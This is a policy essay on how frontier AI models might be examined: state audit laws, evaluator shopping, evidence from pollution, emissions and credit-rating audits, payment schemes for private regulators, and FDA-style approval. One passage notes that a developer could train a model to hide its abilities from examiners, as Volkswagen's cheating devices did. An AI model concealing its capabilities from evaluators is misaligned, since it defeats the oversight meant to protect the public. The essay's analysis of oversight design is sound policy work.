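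California has thus arranged to recognise examiners before requiring much work from them. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, but lawmakers removed that requirement. As of July 2026, California had enacted no bill requiring independent audits of AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Business groups had argued that such a requirement was premature because the supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent". They had reason to worry about unqualified auditors, but few people will build an expensive auditing firm when they may never have clients. If lawmakers wait for the profession to mature before requiring audits, they could wait a long time.

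The two laws may help to end this stalemate. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw them as a first step towards a system with more required audits. OpenAI also welcomed them but said it would prefer a federal requirement for technical assessments. A later law that required audits could refer to examiners who already existed. Until one passes, the two laws give developers little more reason to seek a certificate.

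As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to hold a safety certificate from a government-licensed verifier. California's law has not taken effect, the federal bills have not passed, and no such certificate is publicly known to have come from Connecticut's pilot. Anthropic's ISO certificate did not come from a licensed scheme of this kind. The claim that opt-in certification can attract the most capable developers is therefore untested.

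### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois will require developers to adopt a safety framework and hire an auditor from 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Some other parts, including protections for whistleblowers, take effect in January 2027.

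The audit duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Every year, an independent third party must check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The auditor's report must describe any important departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. State officials can see the report, and the developer must publish a summary.

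OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The demand condition helps explain why this required little sacrifice. An annual audit does not delay a release, so w is zero and the developer pays only the fee and its staff's time, as its large competitors must too. A duty to wait for an examiner before each release would be far more expensive, and the companies' support for the Illinois law is little evidence of whether they would accept such a duty.

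The Illinois law can affect models used in other states, because developers seldom make a separate version for Illinois. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). But only Illinois requires the audit, and a developer could meet that requirement with an auditor that no state had licensed. Under the law, auditors are to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. California's criteria for verification organisations are due the day the Illinois duty begins, so they may come too late to guide the first contracts with auditors.

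The penalties are modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. It is also less than the $5 million fee in the invented case, so a developer that cared only about the fine might prefer to pay it. A large company would probably comply anyway, because an open refusal would alarm customers and invite stricter laws.

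Congress could also replace the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, would have required large developers to hire federally licensed verifiers twice a year. It would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Such a federal law could create stronger demand than Illinois has, because the verifiers would assess whether a developer's safety measures were adequate as well as whether it had followed the rules. If Congress suspended state laws without requiring federal audits, developers would have only voluntary reasons to hire a verifier.

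Even if the Illinois duty survives, it guarantees only that developers will buy an audit. A company that must buy one every year and gains nothing from a stricter one will be tempted to hire the cheapest auditor whose report the Attorney General will accept.

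## What happens when the developer chooses and pays its examiner

An auditor who writes an unfavourable report may lose the client next year, and other developers may hear that the auditor is difficult. The auditor therefore has a reason to be lenient even without a bribe. Developers can exploit this by evaluator shopping, which means choosing the auditor they expect to be most lenient. Anthropic acknowledges this risk in its framework.

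Shopping for an examiner does harm even when every examiner is honest, because the developer can use the result it prefers whenever they disagree. The test in the earlier examples missed 20% of dangerous models. Suppose a developer could take a dangerous model to three examiners who used tests that accurate, whose mistakes were independent, and publish only the best result. The chance that at least one would pass the model is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Real examiners use similar tests and tend to miss the same things, so the increase from 20% would be smaller.

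To measure how much the conflict of interest distorts reports, researchers need to know what an honest examiner would have found. They rarely know this, but some studies of factories and cars have approximated it.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants, most of them textile factories. About half stayed under the old rules. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

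- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year.
- They sent engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this kind, to repeat 20% of the readings unannounced.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the worst quarter to 52,500 for the best half.

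Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. They reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, while the colleges found 19% there. Duflo and colleagues suspect that auditors chose these figures because a reading just below the limit attracts less attention than a very low one.

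The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Even audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen or paid them, so the old rules had led these firms to report less. Average pollution at plants under the new arrangement also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, became cleaner.

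The old system already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. These safeguards did not prevent widespread false reporting while plants chose their auditors and hardly anyone repeated the measurements. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, so some qualified auditors were probably not taking all the readings. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a separate report on the trial, adds that many of the most respected auditors had cut back or given up auditing because they could not do it accurately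 at a profit.

The same report suggests that more government inspections may not be enough to reduce pollution substantially. The regulator used recently retired staff to increase inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year at a random half of a larger group of plants. Citations more than doubled, but costly penalties did not rise significantly, and pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results. The estimated reduction in pollution was about half that from the audit changes, so more inspections may have helped a little. Inspectors could find more violations, but the plants had little to fear unless the regulator imposed a serious penalty.

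This trial is the best evidence that changing who chooses and pays an examiner can change what the examiner reports. The same changes might not remove 80% of false reports about AI, because a second team can check a chimney's pollution with the same instruments, but no instrument measures the chance that a model will help cause an epidemic. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign and compare. The researchers caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. They also suspect that auditors misreport less at the largest plants, where most auditors are big non-profit institutions with reputations to protect, but they had no data to test this. Some AI evaluators may be more like those institutions than like Gujarat's small audit firms.

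### Garages that compete for drivers

In New York State, private garages test the exhaust of their own customers' cars. A driver who expects the car to fail would like a lenient garage, and other people breathe most of the pollution. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. New garages also seemed to use leniency to attract business. The rules restricted test prices, so garages had less scope to compete on price.

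Garages in busy areas might see cleaner cars, and researchers have to rule this out with statistics because competitors weren't assigned at random. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, a newer study of Chile by Barahona, Montero and Skorin, handles this problem better. It used over 15 million inspections of older vehicles and followed the same vehicles and stations as rival stations opened. A new competitor raised the chance that a vehicle would pass at the existing station by nearly 10 percentage points. Giving each local market to a single station lowered approval rates and vehicle emissions without making the service worse.

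Inspectors can also change results without changing the official test. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that the number of cars at each emissions level dropped abruptly at the legal limit. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Like the readings just under the limit in Gujarat, this pattern suggests that examiners may adjust results to meet a published pass mark. If a law sets a score above which a model is too dangerous to release, an unusual number of models scoring just below it should arouse suspicion.

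Like AI developers, drivers pay for the test while strangers bear most of the harm from a false pass. But an evaluator is under more pressure than a garage because it has far fewer customers. A garage that fails one car loses one driver out of thousands, whereas an evaluator with five developers as clients could lose a fifth of its income by failing one model. However, journalists and outside researchers will study a frontier model after its release, which doesn't happen with a used car. An evaluator may therefore fear embarrassment more than a garage does, at least over dangers that outsiders can safely test for.

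### Credit ratings before 2008

The market for credit ratings looked more like frontier AI. Three large agencies rated bonds that banks made from bundles of mortgages. The bank that created a bond chose and paid the agencies that rated it, and a few large banks brought the agencies a lot of business. The bonds were new and complicated, so buyers relied on the ratings. When American house prices fell, many bonds with the highest ratings lost most of their value.

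Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that look for bias in credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency, one that rated complex bundles of debt for clients and another that monitored the ratings afterwards. The monitoring team, which was further from the business side, was more accurate, and the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

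This fits the theory that paying clients influence examiners, but it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because raters weren't assigned at random. The agencies also made honest mistakes. Their models underestimated how many homeowners across the country could default at the same time, and a rater paid by investors could have used the same models. Changing who pays an AI evaluator would likewise not help catch dangers that no evaluator knows how to test for.

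Reputation should have done more to keep credit ratings accurate than it will do for evaluations of catastrophic AI risk. Investors lost money when a rating was wrong, so they had reason to want accurate ones. They could also check ratings against thousands of bonds that either paid or defaulted, whereas AI catastrophes are too rare to reveal most of an evaluator's mistakes.

After the financial crisis began, New York's attorney general reached an agreement in 2008 that required banks to pay rating agencies upfront. A bank could no longer ask several agencies for a view and pay only the one it liked best. A similar rule for AI would require developers to register every examination before it starts and pay for it whatever the result. Regulators would also need to see the results that developers chose not to publish. This would prevent a developer from showing regulators one pass and hiding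 two failures, but the developer could still begin by choosing an examiner with a reputation for leniency.

### How to pay a private regulator

Paying examiners from public money does not by itself make them careful. Bova and colleagues studied what kind of payment would, using a mathematical model of the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose. In the model, each regulator first decides whether to spend money on good staff and tests, which makes it "high-quality", or to save the money and be "low-quality". Companies see which kind of regulator they have and then decide whether to be safe. In the main example, a high-quality regulator catches 60% of reckless companies and a low-quality one catches none. A regulator slows any company it catches to half the speed of a safe one.

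In the earlier race with a 60% risk of disaster, being reckless earned a company more than being safe, even against a safe rival. A 60% detection rate is enough to change that. With a high-quality regulator, a reckless company would earn only about 44 against a safe rival, while a safe company would earn 50. Safety would also earn more against a reckless rival. In this example, the regulator must catch roughly 40% of reckless companies to make safety the more successful strategy. An imperfect examiner can therefore deter recklessness, but a weak one may have no effect.

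High-quality work costs the regulator 1 unit more than low-quality work, and Bova and colleagues assume that the companies' fees don't cover the difference. They compare two ways for the government to pay 1.2 units. Under "bounty incentives", it pays a regulator for each reckless company it catches. Under "vigilant incentives", it pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that let a reckless company through. The table gives the regulator's profit under each.

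| How companies behave | Bounty, high-quality | Bounty, low-quality | Vigilant, high-quality | Vigilant, low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is high-quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always reckless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The government pays the bounty only when a regulator catches a violation. Companies behave when they see a good regulator, so it catches nobody and loses the 1 unit it spent on quality. It then becomes low-quality to save money, and the companies become reckless again. A larger bounty doesn't solve this. With a bounty of 2 units, a high-quality regulator would profit while companies were reckless, but only until they noticed it and became careful. Bova and colleagues add that a regulator paid per violation might exaggerate or invent violations.

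Vigilant incentives pay the regulator for deterrence, even in years when it finds nothing. In the first row of the table, high-quality work earns 0.2 and low-quality work earns nothing, so the regulator has a reason to invest in quality. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of doing the job well. The scheme is weaker when companies have become safe out of habit (bottom row), because a low-quality regulator then misses nothing and keeps the full 1.2. Regulators may become complacent, and some companies will eventually exploit this. In the simulations, vigilant incentives greatly reduced recklessness but did not eliminate it.

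Bova and colleagues also modeled a government regulator with a constant 60% detection rate. It deterred recklessness more reliably than the private market, but it also slowed companies down when the risk was low enough for society to prefer speed. The private market's main advantage in the model was that it avoided this overregulation, because private regulators stopped investing where they could not deter anyone. That advantage shrinks when accidents harm outsiders, and Bova and colleagues accept that overregulation stops being an important concern once this harm is large enough. Their model therefore gives much less reason, for irreversible harms, to prefer private regulators to a government regulator that is equally good at detecting danger.

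The simulations assume 50 regulators and 50 companies that learn by copying whoever earns most. Frontier AI has about five developers, which can plan ahead and may come to know their examiners well. The argument against bounties still holds, because a regulator that plans ahead can also see that good work would leave it with nobody to catch. The argument for vigilant incentives is less certain, because the model leaves out collusion, and a developer that expects to win a large market could offer an examiner far more than the government would.

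### When the first visible mistake is the catastrophe

Under vigilant incentives, the government must find out when a private regulator has missed something, and the model assumes it always does. Suppose good work costs a regulator with one client $1 million a year more than careless work. If the government discovers every miss, a payment just above $1 million makes good work worthwhile. If it discovers only one in ten, a careless regulator with a reckless client still keeps its payment nine times out of ten, so the payment must exceed $10 million. If it discovers one in a hundred, the payment must exceed $100 million.

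Customer complaints may expose a missed software fault within days, but a missed ability to help with a pathogen might stay hidden until somebody uses it. If only a catastrophe can reveal the mistake, the government will recover its payment too late to prevent the deaths. Regulators also cannot learn by watching careless competitors lose money, as they do in the model, because several such catastrophes might badly damage society.

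The government therefore has to define a miss by what a model can do, whether or not anyone has been hurt. If government testers or outside researchers show that a released model gives dangerous help that its examiner failed to report, the examiner should lose its payment. The agency also needs to look for such failures regularly.

Testing examiners on models with planted dangers, as described earlier, would also help. Duflo and colleagues discuss a similar idea from the economist Rahman: an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. They thought this impractical for pollution, since the regulator would have to encourage factories to pollute. It may be easier for AI, because an altered copy of a model can stay in a secure laboratory. But the test would reveal little about how examiners would handle dangers that officials don't yet know how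 to plant.

A government that could reliably discover everything private regulators miss could examine the models itself. Private regulators might still work faster or invent better tests, but Bova and colleagues present them as a complement to government monitoring, not a replacement.

### Remedies

Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in its revised audit scheme of January 2015, according to 3ie, the non-profit that helped fund the trial. The environment ministry's national Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, also provide for random assignment. The rules are meant to add to regulators' own monitoring, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in who holds which powers could still undermine the auditors' credibility. Governments can adopt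 these measures, but adoption doesn't show that the gains from the trial lasted.

The trial tested its changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to work best together, because a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose them. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This is the best evidence on any single change, though the comparison was not randomised.

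Under **random assignment**, evaluators could not attract developers by being lenient. Anthropic suggests it for highly rated evaluators, particularly in high-stakes cases, but its basic proposal would let developers hire their own. With only two or three evaluators able to test for biological risks, there would be little to randomise. But most of the benefit comes from preventing the developer from choosing, which a public agency could also do by assigning evaluators in rotation. Chile's experience suggests that the government could instead hold a competition every few years and give the winner all the work on one kind of risk. Evaluators would still compete, but for the government's approval. No other examiner would be there to notice if the winner did poor work, so the agency would have to repeat some of the winner's tests.

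Assigning evaluators works only if developers have to take part. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about 30% of plants failed to submit one in the first year, and the new arrangement made little difference. A developer can also obstruct an evaluator it cannot dismiss, by providing the model late or refusing to answer questions. An agency therefore needs the power to treat an evaluation as inadequate if the evaluator had too little time or access, as Anthropic proposes.

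**Pooled funding** would replace the developer's direct payment with a common fund. Developers could contribute in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would pay each evaluator a set fee whatever the result. The fee must be high enough for thorough work, or the fund would recreate the cheap audits of Gujarat. If the developers ran the fund together, an evaluator that was strict with all of them could lose its contract as easily as before. A compulsory levy under public control would avoid this, but evaluators would then need protection from officials who might cut their fees for political reasons.

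Of the remedies, **repeat checks** suit a small market best. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants and could revisit only a few, and the trial's checks cost roughly $180 per plant each year. Checking a frontier model costs far more, but there are so few of these models that a government could have a second team repeat the most important tests on every one. The second team should also design some tests of its own, since exact repeats would share any blind spots in the first team's tests. Developers would face a longer delay unless both teams worked at the same time.

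**Public ratings** could help an agency decide which evaluators to assign, but they can also reward evaluators for finding violations, as a bounty would. Bova and colleagues warn that if evaluators earn a good reputation by catching violations, one whose clients behave well will look idle. Anthropic proposes criteria such as the rigour of an evaluator's public reasoning, which the evaluator can demonstrate whether or not it finds a danger. Well-written reports can still be wrong, so a rating should also depend on whether repeat checks confirm the evaluator's findings and whether it detects deliberately planted dangers.

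An evaluator's employee might go easy on a developer in the hope of a highly paid job there, even if a pooled fund pays the evaluator. A **cooling-off period** could bar examiners from joining a company for a year or two after assessing it. None of the studies above tested such a rule, and it would make recruitment harder when few people have the necessary skills. Some would refuse to work for an evaluator if it meant giving up later work at a leading laboratory, so evaluators would have to offer higher pay or compensate staff during the waiting period. Shares in a developer and consulting contracts with it raise the same concern, but they are easier to forbid because an expert can give them up without giving up a career.

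## How government approval before release works

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may take a further step, such as selling it. The regulator needs both powers, because without the power to refuse a product it could only collect information, and without the power to require tests it would often have to guess. Government approval doesn't remove the conflict of interest found in private audits, since drug companies design, run and pay for the trials of their own medicines. But a company with poor results can't take them to a more lenient agency.

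*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for applying approval to AI, goes too far in treating any regulator that can force recalls as an approval regulator "in all but name". The power to force recalls doesn't require anyone to run experiments, and a product stays on sale unless the regulator uses that power.

### A drug's path to patients

In 1937, an American company sold a liquid form of a common drug after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A law passed the next year made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But a company could go ahead if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a fixed period, much as under the American AI Security Act. In 1962, Congress removed that time limit and also required proof that a drug worked.

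A company now begins by testing a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then applies to test the drug on people, and the FDA takes up to 30 days to review the application. Phase I trials look for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers, while phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. A single phase can last from a few months to four years. The company then submits all its results in a new drug application, which a team of FDA experts has six to ten months to review.

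If the FDA refuses, it sends the company a letter listing the problems. The company can gather more evidence and reapply, ask for a hearing or give up. If the FDA approves the drug, it can still demand further studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

### A model's path to release

*Certified Safe* adapts this process to AI, though it borrows even more from how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft. Developers would tell a new federal agency how much computing power they planned to use for training. For models above 10²⁶ operations, they would need permission at several stages.

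| Stage | What the developer submits | What the agency decides | What follows if the agency isn't satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The model's design, a timetable, predictions of its abilities, and safety and security plans | Whether training may begin | Training can't start |
| During training | Test results from unfinished versions | Whether the model's abilities match the predictions | New predictions, tighter security or a pause |
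| Before release | Test results and arguments for each safety requirement | Whether the developer may release the model, and to whom | More evidence, changes to the model or a narrower release |
| After release | Incident reports and new test results | Whether the permission should continue | A fine, suspension or withdrawal |

A board of officials and independent machine-learning experts would make the main decisions. During the months of training, the agency would write the safety requirements and the developer would plan tests for each one, so that much of the paperwork would be ready by the time training ended. A developer that failed a requirement could change the model, but it would then have to repeat many of the tests, so it might prefer to ask for permission to release the same model to fewer users.

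The developer would run most of the tests itself and could cheat. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and a developer could train a model to hide its abilities from examiners. The agency would therefore have full access to the model. It would run some tests of its own and repeat a sample of the developer's, preferably without saying in advance which ones. It would also have to make sure the developer released the model it had submitted and wasn't secretly using another one.

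Writing the requirements may be harder than enforcing them. American aviation rules are specific enough to require that emergency lights work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. No comparable set of rules exists for frontier models. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that approval can't succeed without much more work on what to require and how to prove that a model complies.

### The evidence that approval produces

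A regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would gather on its own. In the earlier invented example, 2% of new models are dangerous, and a model that passes the test still has about a 0.4% chance of being dangerous. Suppose an agency will approve a model only if that chance is below 0.1%. The model would then have to pass a second test, equally accurate and with errors independent of the first, which would lower the chance to about 0.09%. Without the agency, the developer would have no financial reason to pay for either test.

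Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of approval comes from the experiments, not from the agency's decision. Much of the benefit also comes from the experiments. Doctors can learn from the results how to use a drug and what side effects to expect, even if the agency never rejects a drug. Similarly, a developer could learn from tests of its model which safeguards to strengthen.

Companies have a much stronger reason to produce evidence while they are waiting for permission to sell a product than after it is on sale. In research that Carpenter and Ezell cite, companies had promised 85 further studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those promises. Some of the remaining studies may have needed more time.

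Drug companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because they will need its approval again and their newest products tend to be the most profitable. AI developers would probably feel the same pressure, since newer models quickly replace their old ones.

### Approving the dangerous and blocking the safe

An agency can err by approving a dangerous product or by blocking a safe one. Stricter tests make the first error rarer and the second more common. Of 1,000 models in the example, a single test would let through 4 dangerous ones and block 49 safe ones. Requiring models to pass both tests would let through only about 1 dangerous model but block 96 safe ones.

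In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to measure how many useful medicines the 1962 drug law kept off the market. He found that companies had introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out whether the law was responsible, he used mainly the growth in prescriptions to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without it, and got about 41 a year. He also noted that the United States introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain just before the law, but only about half as many as Britain in the late 1960s.

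Peltzman then compared the benefits patients lost from effective drugs with the money they saved on useless ones. He concluded that the law cost them as much as a 5–10% tax on drugs would. In his wider research, he estimated the net yearly cost in preventable illness and death at $300–400 million, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile.

Peltzman's prediction relied on only 15 years of data, and companies might have become more cautious after the drug disasters of the time even without a new law. The 1973 paper also leaves out the law's effects on safety. More importantly for AI, the FDA was already checking whether drugs were safe before 1962. Peltzman measured the effect of also requiring proof that drugs worked and controlling trials more tightly. An AI regulator concerned only with catastrophes wouldn't ask developers to prove that their models were useful. His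 results are a serious warning about demanding too much evidence, but they don't show that a safety check alone would do as much harm.

Congress passed the 1962 law after thalidomide, a drug taken by pregnant women, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the old law. In a 2024 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the agency would probably have approved thalidomide eventually, and that even the 1962 rules wouldn't have stopped it. If they are right, the FDA's tests protected Americans less than its delay, which lasted until reports of birth defects arrived from Europe. Waiting worked, but only because other people had already suffered and Americans could learn from it. If a harm could spread around the world, no country could safely wait to see what happened elsewhere.

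President Kennedy gave an award to Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who had held up thalidomide. An official who approves a useful drug a year early is unlikely to receive one, because nobody can identify the patients saved, while deaths from a bad drug lead to hearings and newspaper stories. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Hooper and Henderson's claim that the 1962 law has caused "six decades of lost lives" by preventing useful drugs from being developed.

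Agencies can move faster when everyone can see the harm caused by delay. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later economic study, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". But an essay on the Cato Institute's website noted that while some critics thought the FDA rejected drugs too readily, others thought it approved them too readily.

Whether an agency should fear the first error more depends on the size of the harm. In the example, requiring the second test would stop about 3 more dangerous models out of 1,000 but block 47 more safe ones, each worth 90. That would be worthwhile only if a dangerous model caused a loss of more than about 1,300. The second test would be a waste if the developer could limit the loss to 100 by recalling the model, but clearly worthwhile if the loss were 10,000. An agency that deals with irreversible harms can therefore be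 right to use a level of caution that would be excessive for recallable products.

But officials' fear of blame doesn't match this calculation. They might hold up a model because it could embarrass them, even if its faults were easy to fix. A short list of catastrophic-risk categories would help prevent this. Officials might also be too relaxed about disasters that have never happened. The FDA became cautious after people died. The first officials at an AI agency would hear constantly from impatient developers, but might not hear from any victims until it was too late.

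### Where models differ from medicines

A drug is a particular molecule, and researchers can combine the results from thousands of patients who took it. AI models are harder to define. Developers retrain them and customers connect them to new tools, so a model's abilities can change after an examiner tests it. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether the agency should also approve what these customers do. The customers often know too little about the model to test it properly, and may not be able to get the information they need.

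Frequent updates make this problem worse. Suppose each update has a 0.1% chance of giving a model a dangerous ability. A model updated weekly would then have about a 5% chance of gaining one within a year, which is more than the 2% chance that it was dangerous initially. Exempting updates would therefore leave a large gap, but examining each one thoroughly would take too long, particularly when an update fixes a security hole.

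*Certified Safe* suggests that developers notify the agency when they retrain a released model to make it safer. The model would normally stay available while the developer repeated a sample of the tests, with more tests for larger changes. Under a related arrangement, the FDA can approve in advance a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a medical device that uses AI. These are sensible ways to handle routine updates, but the agency would still need to recognise when an apparently minor change had made a model much more dangerous.

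Regulators would also need to regularly revise which models they examine. In 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. If regulators examined only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, they would eventually miss dangerous models trained with less.

Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of good indicators of catastrophic risk may be an even greater obstacle. Doctors know how to recognise liver damage, and large trials can show how often a drug causes it, but nobody can run thousands of trials to find out how often a model leads to an epidemic. Examiners may also fail to imagine the right danger. Before 2008, for example, regulators tested financial institutions against hypothetical crises but didn't consider a severe enough fall in house prices.

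An agency could avoid part of this problem by testing what a model can do instead of estimating how likely a disaster is. It could check whether a model helps a beginner through the difficult steps of making a pathogen, without knowing how many people would try to make one. The agency would still have to decide how much help was too much, and that decision would rest more on judgment than the FDA's decisions usually do.

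The third difference is that a dangerous drug mainly harms the people who take it. The FDA can therefore let a company begin with a few volunteers and stop the trial if they fall ill. Limiting a model to a few users makes misuse less likely, but doesn't limit the harm if one of those users starts an epidemic. Other countries' rules also matter more when harm can cross borders, and developers might move to wherever the rules were weakest. European drug regulation was once more lenient than American but later became stricter, which Carpenter and Ezell give as a reason for optimism.

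Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments experiment with lighter rules and learn from them, as American drug regulation developed over most of a century. But that process relied partly on learning from disasters such as thalidomide where the rules were inadequate, and they acknowledge that society might not recover from the worst AI risks. Governments can learn from minor incidents and from tests, but they shouldn't plan to wait for a comparable AI disaster.

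### Third Way and the Center for Data Innovation

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Castro responded in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, that AI models have more in common with software and speech than with medicines. American law generally punishes harmful speech after publication rather than requiring permission beforehand.

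This is a good reason not to let officials judge a model's political opinions. It is less convincing when a model can break into computers or help someone make a weapon, because then the concern is what people can do with the model.

Castro also warned that approval would be slow, noting that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. He expected American developers to lose ground while foreign ones released models that anyone could download. He would prefer to improve computer security and give CAISI more money for voluntary testing. Better security would help against any attacker, whichever model they used, but it wouldn't protect people from a pathogen. A voluntary test also doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model that fails it.

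Sexton, writing for Third Way in August, agreed that the government might abuse its power over releases. But he thought it already had that power in practice, after officials suspended access to an Anthropic model in June without a systematic evaluation. He argued that a law with clear criteria would make decisions more predictable. Under his proposal, evaluations would be as transparent as practical, and any decision to block a model would be temporary and reversible where possible. Defenders of critical infrastructure could use a new model before the public did. Examiners would also consult intelligence agencies, which may know about threats that developers don't.

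Sexton's argument is stronger on this point, provided that a new law also limits officials' existing emergency powers. If the law only added an approval requirement, officials would have two ways to punish a company they disliked. The law could reduce that risk by requiring written reasons and letting developers appeal to a court. These safeguards would not make the agency fast, so Castro's objection about delay remains serious for models whose dangers are mild or easy to correct.

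### Whether approval protects large developers

Castro worries that AI companies would compete on "regulatory positioning" instead of technical merit. Other critics say that approval would protect the largest developers from competition. An established company can keep selling its older models while it waits for a decision, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell. A start-up that spends $20 million a month would have to raise another $120 million to get through a six-month review. Large companies would also have more experience with the process, and Carpenter and Ezell note that a good reputation with a regulator can speed up approval.

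Experience with drugs supports the concern that requiring government approval reduces competition. Reason reports Peltzman's estimate that the 1962 law cost consumers $50 million a year in higher prices by reducing competition. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that after the government made it easier to sell generic drugs from 2017, many more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell.

*Certified Safe* treats the burden on small companies as a minor problem, because only very expensive models would need approval. Training costs already exclude most start-ups from the frontier. But the agency would have to include cheaper models as they became more capable, and smaller companies would then need approval too. Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that approval may work best when there are few companies to watch. A regulator might therefore find a small industry convenient, even though the public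 would benefit from more competition.

Sexton wants rules that don't deter responsible competitors. The government could charge fees according to revenue, pay for the standard tests and set deadlines for its own decisions. But it would make little sense to exempt small companies from tests for biological weapons, since a pathogen made with a start-up's model would be just as deadly. Approval rules could entrench established companies, which is a good reason to apply them to as few models as possible, but that risk does little to justify leaving a dangerous model unexamined.

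### China's filing system

China already requires many AI services to undergo government review before they reach the public. Its 2023 rules for generative AI cover public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. A provider must assess the security of its service and file the results with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials review the filing, and the provider must complete the process before launch, so in practice it works as approval. China introduced filing and security assessments for recommendation algorithms in 2022, according to the law firm Han Kun's overview of the country's AI rules (2026).

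By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national process, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 435 applications had completed a separate local registration for products built on models already filed. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 48 more services and 46 more applications for January and February, and a later Digital Policy Alert notice lists another 72 services and 49 applications for March and April. This brings the totals to 868 services and 530 applications by the end of April 2026.

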